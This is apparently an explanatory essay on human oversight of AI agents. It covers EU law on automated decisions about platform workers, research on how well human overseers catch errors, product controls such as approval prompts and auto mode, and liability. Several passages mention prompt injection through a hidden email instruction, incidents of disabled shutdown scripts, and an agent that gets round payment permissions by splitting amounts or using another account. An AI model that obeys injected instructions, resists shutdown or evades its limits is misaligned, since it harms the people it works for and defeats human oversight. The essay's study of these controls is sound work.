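The operator would lose little by following the stricter column. The agent could still assign 3,000 orders an hour, because those decisions can stay automatic. If it recommended 40 suspensions a day and a manager spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take her less than seven hours. Fraud in progress is harder to handle, because the agent isn't allowed to suspend an account itself. If someone steals a courier's phone at two in the morning and starts collecting food with it, the operator needs a person on call to suspend the account. The agent could probably ask for a new login first, since confirming who is using the account doesn't suspend the courier.

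The Directive doesn't cover the office assistant, and Article 22 hardly affects it while it books trains and pays invoices. But if a manager asks it to rank forty job applicants and it emails rejections to the lowest thirty-five, Article 22 applies to the firm. This is true whoever provides the assistant and whether or not it is a high-risk system, and the postponement of the AI Act's duties doesn't delay it. The firm would need a person to decide on the rejections, or an exception that it would struggle to justify.

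### Complying in form only

The easiest way to comply with either law on paper is to have someone click "approve". An employee might receive a list of 40 recommended suspensions each morning and confirm them all at once, and a human would technically have taken the decisions. Article 10(5) doesn't contain the word "meaningful", so an operator could argue that it requires nothing more. National courts will probably reject this argument and borrow the reasoning of the Amsterdam judgment, since otherwise the requirement of a human decision would protect no one. They could also cite the Directive's requirement that overseers have the training and authority to override decisions.

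Proving that a review was empty is harder. If the manager agrees with the agent 99 times out of 100, she may be approving suspensions without checking them, or the agent may be good at finding fraud. A judge would need to know how long she spent on each case, whether she saw the courier's account and how many suspensions were later found to be wrong.

A rule that humans adopt in advance shouldn't satisfy Article 10(5) or Article 22. For example, an operator's directors could decide that any account rated below 4.2 closes automatically, then say that the agent only carries out their decision. That may be enough under UNESCO's Recommendation, but Article 10(5) covers "any decision" about a worker's account, and Article 22 requires someone to consider the individual case. If adopting the rule were enough, Uber could have defended its rating threshold by pointing out that an employee had chosen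 the number.

The hardest method to detect is to leave the account open and send the courier less work, so that her orders fall from twenty a day to four. This could be a decision of equivalent detriment, if she can show that there was a decision. Wang explains that showing this is difficult because the courier sees only that she has less work, not whether demand fell, customers' preferences changed or the algorithm moved her down the list. Wang suggests that platforms should keep dated records that link changes in a worker's ranking to the work available at the time. Reviewers could then compare her with similar couriers in the same weeks.

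A court can sometimes deal with this kind of penalty without Article 22. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo, whose system gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The judges could treat this as discrimination because they knew which rule the system applied.

### Why claimants have been able to enforce these rules

These cases began with a particular decision about someone, such as a refused loan or a closed account. If Uber closed a driver's account, a judge can ask whether a person or a program closed it. The principle that "AI must remain under human control" doesn't specify a particular decision for a judge to examine.

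The person who lost the money or the job also had a reason to complain and the legal standing to do it, so a regulator didn't have to discover the problem. But few individuals could have managed alone. The drivers in Amsterdam had the support of a union and a campaign group, and the French complaint came through a human rights organisation. People also need to know they have the right. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

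Courts and regulators could then use the company's records to test its account of what happened. Drivers obtained some of these records through their GDPR right to request their own data. Unions therefore worry about another part of the data reform, which would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider abusive. A platform might call a request abusive when it comes from a courier who wants evidence for a lawsuit. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

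Enforcement has been slow despite these rules. The French drivers complained in 2020, the practices ended in 2022 and the fine came in 2026, with an appeal still to come. A driver whom the software wrongly deactivated in 2019 would have had to find other work long before the fine. In countries that have implemented the Directive, its two-week limit for answering a request for review would help a courier much sooner.

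This kind of enforcement does not cover cases like the office assistant's. If the assistant pays a forged invoice, the act is identifiable and the log is probably complete, but the victim is the firm itself, which may have switched off the approval prompt.

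## When a human overseer has real control

A law can require a human to decide on a suspension, but that does little for the courier if the human can't tell when the agent is wrong. Every formulation of human control relies on someone being able to tell, whether it's the manager at the dashboard or the director who approves the agent. Philosophers have tried to define what it takes for a person to control a machine, and researchers have tested how well people do it.

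### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says that the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Governments still haven't agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective.

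The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that is their own. A driver who brakes for a child meets both requirements, but someone acting under hypnosis probably doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory to machines with two conditions:

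- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a courier's deliveries slow down because a car has hit her bicycle. Any decent manager would count that as a reason against suspending her. If the agent suspends her anyway and nobody corrects it, the tracking condition fails. Tracing may also fail. The manager doesn't know how the agent calculates its fraud scores, the developer has never met a courier, and the director who approved the agent understands neither the scores nor the job.

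Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An emergency brake that stops a train automatically can be under meaningful human control if it works as its engineers intended and one of them can answer for it. But a manager who clicks "approve" 600 times an hour may have no meaningful control. The weakness of the tracking condition is that someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. The platform's operator would probably include the cost of late deliveries, and the couriers would object to how much weight it gets.

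### Five conditions for effective oversight

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, to work out more practical conditions for effective oversight. Baum and Laux, who compared overseers to gates and switches, both contributed to the resulting framework. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of an AI system. By its standard, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so oversight that never changes an outcome is ineffective however well the company documents it.

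They set three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening in it. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it could fail for the courier agent's manager |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Access to the relevant signs in time | The dashboard shows a fraud score but not that the restaurant was closed |
| Information detection | The ability to notice those signs | One wrong suspension is hidden among 200 correct ones |
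| Information interpretation | The ability to judge what they mean | She reads a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of fraud, which it isn't |
| Oversight capability | Authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others | Her boss questions every account she restores |
| Intervention feasibility | A remedy that works in the situation at a bearable cost | The only way to stop the agent is to stop all deliveries |

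The framework builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which requires four things of the overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Article 14 of the AI Act mostly concerns the first two, so it does little to help if the manager is exhausted at the end of a night shift or doesn't care whether the agent is right. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop overseers with bad or conflicting intentions, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

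Adding overseers doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches could have the same problem. The Act requires the two people to verify a match separately, which should reduce the risk if neither can see the other's answer first.

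Gaube and colleagues think that live oversight may not be feasible for systems in which several agents interact, and that developers might have to build in limits before deployment. Baum and Laux take a similar view of agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

Doubts about human overseers predate AI agents. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He found that they rested on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can provide that oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote the phrase with approval in *Humanwashing* (2026).

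A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The difference was small, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. This measure expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The combinations did worse when the AI was better than the person, and did better when the person was better than the AI. This is a problem for oversight duties, because the person adds less as the AI improves. But average accuracy is a harsh standard for an overseer, because she could lower it slightly and still be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

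The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. The researchers assigned the professionals to three groups:

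- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI preferred one applicant most strongly, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the shorter conference paper on the experiment.

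Yet the generic AI shifted the professionals' choices. Without AI, they slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The fair AI removed this preference. According to the conference paper, the generic AI turned the preference into a bias against women, but the full report finds this reversal mainly among male professionals. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. German professionals discriminated against Italians even with the fair AI, because they could override it.

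People can thus ignore most of an AI's advice and still pick up its prejudice. They can also do worse by ignoring it. Bankers with the generic AI earned about 110 points per loan and would have earned 120 by following every recommendation. The gap probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants, but the professionals did no better than chance.

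Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months. An AI offered the recruiters a list of candidates for each vacancy, and they could use it or skip it. Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of being selected from the database by a man's, so that 1 means parity:

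| How the candidates were selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched themselves | 0.85 |

Within the last group, the candidates recruiters took from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards in their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. Correcting the AI's choices helped, though less than searching for other candidates did.

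The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the jobs in each row may differ in other ways. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified, and Kaya works at Jobindex. Even so, the recruiters had two advantages over the professionals in the laboratory. They could search independently, and the search results hid each candidate's name, photo and gender. An operator could easily do something similar by hiding couriers' names from the manager who reviews suspensions.

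### People checking an agent's work

Choosing between two applicants is simpler than checking what an agent has done over several minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a "silent defect" that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem or misread the evidence they saw.

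In earlier interviews with twelve regular AI users, some said they knowingly checked less when little was at stake or the AI had done well before. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". A visible mistake can restore an overseer's attention, so an agent that rarely makes visible mistakes may be harder to supervise than a less reliable one.

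Better displays give overseers only limited help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants, using an agent that operates a web browser. Participants in the first study were employees of a large technology firm who knew how agents work, but they and the agent still got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In another task, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in a shopping basket that contained two.

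The researchers then designed a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With only twelve participants, these figures are rough, but the combination is worrying because a firm that measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the new display a success.

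Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that professional developers sometimes took a related shortcut, treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both groups judged the agent partly by evidence that came with its work.

For the office assistant, a forged invoice is an example of a silent defect. The amount matches the order and the supplier's name is right, but the bank account is wrong. The assistant's log shows that it compared the invoice with the order, so an employee who checks the payment by reading the log will probably approve it. She would catch the forgery if she compared the account number with the one the firm paid last time, or phoned the supplier on a number that isn't on the invoice.

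### How an oversight duty can do harm

If overseers miss many errors, requiring them may do more harm than good. Green argued that oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the results. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They object particularly to the phrase "human in the loop", because it suggests safety without specifying what the person sees, when they can step in or whether doing so makes any difference.

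The overseer may also take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

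A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was clearly at fault, but accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about a known problem, that people who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention.

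In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and contributed less to the crash than those who had a choice. Their reaction was reasonable, because philosophers usually require both knowledge and causal influence for moral responsibility. A manager who can only click "approve" has a good case that the suspensions aren't her fault, though her employer may not accept it.

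The harm the duty does depends on what would happen without it. If a city would otherwise ban automatic fraud checks on welfare claims, and allows them only because an official signs off on each result, a weak overseer makes things worse. The courier platform would run its agent anyway, so a poor overseer probably does the couriers little harm, unless a court accepts her signature as the human decision that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. The manager wouldn't have to pay the AI Act's fines, but she could still lose her job.

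### Training, time and authority

Supporters of oversight can reply that these overseers had poor working conditions. Training is the most popular remedy. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that regulators assume people already have the skill to oversee AI, when schools and employers would have to teach it. The paper offers no data, and the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that general knowledge isn't enough. The professionals in its study were experienced, and the researchers had told them exactly how the generic AI could discriminate.

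Practice on the actual system might work better. At Jobindex, the recruiters who used the AI's list selected a more balanced group of candidates over time. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the top of the list also became slightly more balanced, although nobody retrained the AI, so a change in the database may explain some of the improvement. Overseers can also lose skills. A manager who has spent three years only reviewing the agent's recommendations may no longer know how to investigate fraud herself.

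More time should help if the overseer has something useful to do with it. The Jobindex candidates whom recruiters contacted were more balanced than those they had only seen in a list, which fits the idea that careful consideration reduces bias. But ten more minutes with the agent's log wouldn't reveal that the bank account was wrong. The courier platform should therefore give the manager at least one source of information that the agent didn't produce for each decision she reviews, such as a phone call with the courier.

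Formal authority isn't enough either. In follow-up interviews, thirteen of the Joint Research Centre's participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. If the courier platform pays the manager a bonus for low fraud losses, every account she restores could reduce her pay, even if she has full authority to restore it. The Platform Work Directive bans dismissing or disciplining overseers for overriding the system, but the platform could still influence her through the bonus. It would be better to pay her the same whatever she decides.

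### Measuring whether overseers catch errors

An override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that people reject. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a strong warning sign that they aren't paying attention, but a rate above zero is little evidence by itself that they are. The Joint Research Centre's professionals rejected recommendations constantly and gained nothing from it.

Suppose the courier agent recommends 1,000 suspensions and 50 of them are wrong. One manager rejects 50 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong. Another also rejects 50 but picks them at random, so she catches only two or three of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, the operator has to know which recommendations were wrong.

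The courier platform could test its manager by planting errors. Airports test screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. The platform could add two invented cases of an innocent courier to each day's list, with evidence of innocence that the manager would find if she looked. After a month it would know roughly how often she catches such errors, and she would get the feedback that the professionals in the experiment said they lacked. The test would also fit the framework of Gaube and colleagues, who treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to distinguish real warning signs from noise. An inspector could ask for the result, which would be far more informative than a training certificate.

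The operator should also measure how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A firm that compared only accuracy could have bought the system that needs about a third more human review.

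A bias against couriers with foreign names shows only in the totals, so planted errors wouldn't reveal it. Green proposed requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends continuous monitoring of results and guidelines on when to override the AI. Institutional review of this kind moves some responsibility from the manager to the institution, which answers part of Elish's objection. It works only if the reviewers can change or withdraw the agent, rather than just sign off on it.

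### What laboratory studies can't show

Laboratory studies may make overseers look better than they are. Participants work for an hour or so, know that researchers are watching, and often see many errors in that time. The courier platform's manager, in her third year in the job, might see one serious error a week. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

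In other respects, the experiment puts overseers at a disadvantage. An experienced manager knows which restaurants are always late, can ask a colleague and hears from couriers when she gets something wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only six facts about each stranger and couldn't ask questions. They told the researchers that the set-up resembled their work, but objected to the choice of characteristics and the way the AI presented its advice. Paying participants according to how well a stranger adds up numbers also can't recreate the pressure from a boss who wants fewer fraud losses.

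Workplace records have a different weakness. They rarely show whether a decision was correct. Jobindex doesn't know whether employers hired the candidates its recruiters contacted. If a platform suspends an innocent courier and she finds other work without complaining, the platform may never learn of its mistake.

A field experiment could avoid some of these problems. The operator could randomly assign half of the recommended suspensions to managers who see only the agent's reasons, and the other half to managers who must first speak to the courier. Independent investigators would then examine a sample from both groups, including accounts that stayed open. The operator would have to pay for the extra calls and accept that the investigators might find its current reviews worthless.

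## What the formulations require of deployed agents

People control a running agent mostly through a few product features. They can make it ask before it acts, restrict the tools and data it can reach, cap its spending, read its logs or stop it. The law requires some of these controls for some agents, guidance recommends more, and companies decide on the rest.

### What the controls do

An approval prompt only delays an action, while a permission limit prevents it. An office assistant without access to the bank account, for example, can't pay anyone. A spending cap blocks any payment above a set amount. Logs help people find a mistake but rarely prevent the first one. A stop command ends the task but can't recall an email already sent.

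A limit is much stronger when software outside the language model enforces it. If the firm writes "never spend more than €500" in the assistant's instructions, the model will usually comply, but it can misread an invoice or follow a contrary instruction hidden in an email, an attack known as prompt injection. If the card issuer sets the €500 limit, it holds in both cases.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, requests approval for every action by default. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, describes the alternatives. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools, which is safe but hinders tasks that need the internet. Another mode skips all permission requests. In "auto mode", which Anthropic added later, a second AI model replaces the person who approves actions.

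Users had been approving 93% of the prompts. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, warns against concluding that nobody reviews anything. Most of the prompts may well have been for harmless actions. Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompts, which tire people out, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the actions it was meant to stop. A delivery platform couldn't use a second model to approve suspensions where the Platform Work Directive applies, because a human has to make that decision.

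### Singapore's framework

Singapore published a guide for organisations that deploy agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The law firm summary Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts:

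1. Assess the risks and limit them before deployment.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable.
3. Put technical controls and processes in place.
4. Enable users to act responsibly.

Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes a framework whose first part includes limits on an agent's powers and whose second part concerns human accountability "at critical points". The framework's technical controls cover the agent's whole life cycle. Users should also get information and training.

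A firm that followed this guide would decide, before switching on the office assistant, that the assistant may read calendars but not personnel files. It would probably treat payments as a critical point and have an employee approve them. The guide applies whether or not the assistant is high-risk, so it covers many agents that the EU AI Act's oversight duties leave out. The operator of the courier agent could also follow the guide, but might argue that a suspension isn't a critical point because a manager can reverse it.

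Singapore's framework is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that it applies to organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them, and that both remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That accountability comes from ordinary law, so a firm that ignores the framework still can't defend itself in a lawsuit by blaming the agent.

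### The UK regulators and Meta's agent

Four British regulators that work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) took a similar position on responsibility in a joint statement of 30 October 2026. They are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The DRCF's official page, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains that the statement sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. For a company that deploys one, this means the agent's autonomy does not reduce the company's responsibility.

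The statement is more definite than the forum's March discussion paper, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which warns readers not to take it as an indication of policy. The paper still gives companies an idea of what the regulators care about. A commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), picks out auditable records, limited access to data, thresholds at which an agent defers to a person, and review that is more than a formality.

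The regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November about what they expect from companies that launch agents (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open". Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the UK eight days after the letter.

The CMA published its view of Muse on the same day. The CMA (2026) says suppliers must make sure that consumers can easily control what an agent may access and how much it does alone, and must explain what each choice will change. It adds that terms and conditions "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". Meta had told the regulator its plans several weeks earlier and changed its terms after they talked.

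This is one of the few cases in which a regulator has got a named company to change something over an agent. Since April 2025, the CMA has also had the leverage of being able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law. But the change it reported concerns Meta's contract, and it is still reviewing how Muse works in practice.

This would do little for the people affected by the two example agents, because consumer law protects people who buy something for private purposes. The office assistant's customer is a firm, and the couriers are not the courier agent's customers. An employee who used Muse to plan her own holiday would have a right to clear controls, but she may not have that right with the assistant at work.

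### Which controls the law requires

The table sorts the controls as they stand in the EU, with recommendations from elsewhere.

| Control | Required by EU law | Recommended | Left to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | In effect, for suspending platform workers and for some other significant decisions about people | Human accountability at critical points (Singapore) | Whether an agent asks before most bookings, emails and purchases |
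| Permission limits | For personal data, which an agent may use only as far as its purpose requires | Limits on an agent's powers in general (Singapore) | Which tools to connect |
| Spending cap | No general duty | One possible way to limit risk in advance | Whether to have one, and how high |
| Logs | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Auditable records (DRCF's discussion paper) | What other agents record, and for how long |
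| Stop command | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A way to override or retire risky systems (OECD) | How other agents stop, and what happens to unfinished work |

Laws that aren't about AI can fill some of the gaps. EU payment law generally requires a bank to authenticate whoever makes an online payment and to tie the authentication to the amount and the payee, which is effectively an approval prompt. Banks can exempt trusted payees and some secure corporate systems, so the firm's arrangement with its bank may restrict the office assistant more than anything its seller built.

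### How people use the controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what users do with these controls. The researchers followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish and drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the interface that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, they couldn't read the underlying conversations, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify them.

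People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

Many users thus move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they get to know the product. Anthropic sees the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, because users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. But in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and Anthropic concedes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The study doesn't measure whether people interrupted in time to prevent damage.

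The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An employee who gives an agent a 45-minute task is likely to do something else while it runs.

In the sample of tool calls, about 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have some form of human involvement, and only 0.8% were irreversible. The true share with human involvement is probably below 73%, because Claude sometimes identified it where there was none. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%), partly because they don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

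The 0.8% figure doesn't apply to the office assistant, because nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version of a file. Two of the assistant's six steps for the trip to Lyon, the email to the supplier and the payment, are hard to undo.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight and trains its models to do it. Stopping to ask can't help when the model doesn't detect a problem, such as a convincing forged invoice.

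Anthropic argues from these results that lawmakers shouldn't require people to approve every action. It says such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that it would be better to ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can run the code to see if it works. Its researchers acknowledge that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. The argument against approving every action is still sound, but it leaves room for a rule that a human must approve a suspension.

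A more recent survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, covers a field where mistakes are expensive. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times's reporting, 80% of responding institutions had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades at all.

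Only about 100 institutions completed the whole questionnaire, and they described their own practices. Still, the result suggests that companies keep people in charge, even without an AI-specific duty to do so, when a bad decision could lose them a lot of money. A delivery platform has less reason to be careful, because the courier bears most of the cost of a wrongful suspension.

### What developers disclose

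A director who approves an agent needs to know how it behaves when something goes wrong, but public information rarely helps. Besides the missing safety entries, Staufer and colleagues found that most developers share little about evaluations or effects on society. According to University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the 30 agents have their own system card, a formal document on an agent's behaviour, autonomy and risks; developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and 23 have no data from outside testing.

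The most autonomous agents do only slightly better. Thirteen agents showed what the AI Agent Index calls frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the product as an agent for four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, were at the two highest levels of the Index's autonomy scale, where the user can approve or observe but has little chance to intervene mid-task. Business agents often start lower on the scale because staff direct them closely during setup, but staff then leave them to run.

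Developers may have run unpublished tests, and large customers may see the results under a confidentiality agreement. But the British financial survey suggests that customers often don't know much either. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered most important. Only 24% of the institutions said they understood such systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, 凤凰网 reports. If banks with large technology departments know this little, the medium-sized firm with the office assistant can hardly know more. Its directors are in command in the Expert Group's sense, but they decide without knowing how often the assistant pays the wrong account.

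### Microsoft's draft code

A developer can also try to build respect for human control into the model. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI in September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects the draft to growing concern in the industry. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

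This last rule is the most useful one for agents. Suppose the office assistant has to pay an invoice by five o'clock, and the employee who approves payments has gone home. An agent that puts the deadline first might look for another account with a higher limit, or split the amount into smaller payments. Under Microsoft's code, the agent should leave the invoice unpaid and report why. The shutdown rule addresses incidents like the disabled shutdown scripts described in TC260's framework.

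Outsiders could test the rule by giving an agent a task that it can't complete within its permissions and seeing whether it fails. But the code is a draft, Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and a revised version is supposed to guide development only from 2027. The code could gain some legal force indirectly, because British consumer law requires an agent to work as its supplier presents it.

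The code doesn't specify whose control counts. An agent that puts human control first will suspend slow couriers if the delivery platform's operator tells it to.

### Who is liable when an agent causes harm

When an AI system harms someone, authorities usually hold the business that deployed it responsible to that person. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance to this effect on 18 November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises a refund policy the company doesn't have. The company may be liable under the Fair Trading Act even if it bought the chatbot from someone else, because it "remains accountable for the outcome". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal had already rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger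 who had relied on the chatbot's wrong advice about a discount.

This helps victims, who know which company they dealt with but seldom know who made its software. It is less clear who should ultimately bear the cost. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* explains that the DRCF calls this the "many hands problem", because the company behind the model, the company that built the agent and the company that uses it may each have contributed to the harm.

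Suppose the office assistant sends a supplier's confidential prices to the supplier's competitor. The supplier can make a claim against the firm. The firm blames the seller, whose software picked the wrong address. The seller blames the language model's developer, which had released a new version the week before. Both the seller and the developer point out that the firm had turned off approval for emails. The log might show who is right if it records which version of the model was running. According to the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF expects greater autonomy, opaque interactions between agents and cascading errors to make responsibility harder to establish. A company can therefore remain fully responsible in law even when its responsibility is very difficult to prove.

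There are good reasons to hold the deployer liable, since it chose the task, keeps the savings and can restrict the agent's permissions. But a small firm can't test a language model, while the developer can correct a fault for every customer at once. The developer can't foresee every use, though, and might respond to heavy liability by blocking harmless ones. It would make sense for liability to follow control, so that the deployer pays for harm resulting from permissions it granted and the seller pays if a spending cap it advertised doesn't work. In practice the seller usually writes the contract, and a small customer has little power to change it.

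The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, such as a courier's lost income or a payment to a fraudster. In 2025, the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

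The prospect of paying damages can lead a company to set sensible limits voluntarily. This should work for payments, since the company loses its own money. It works badly for suspensions, because a courier who loses a few hundred euros would have to spend more than that on a lawyer to recover it.

### What it costs to review every decision

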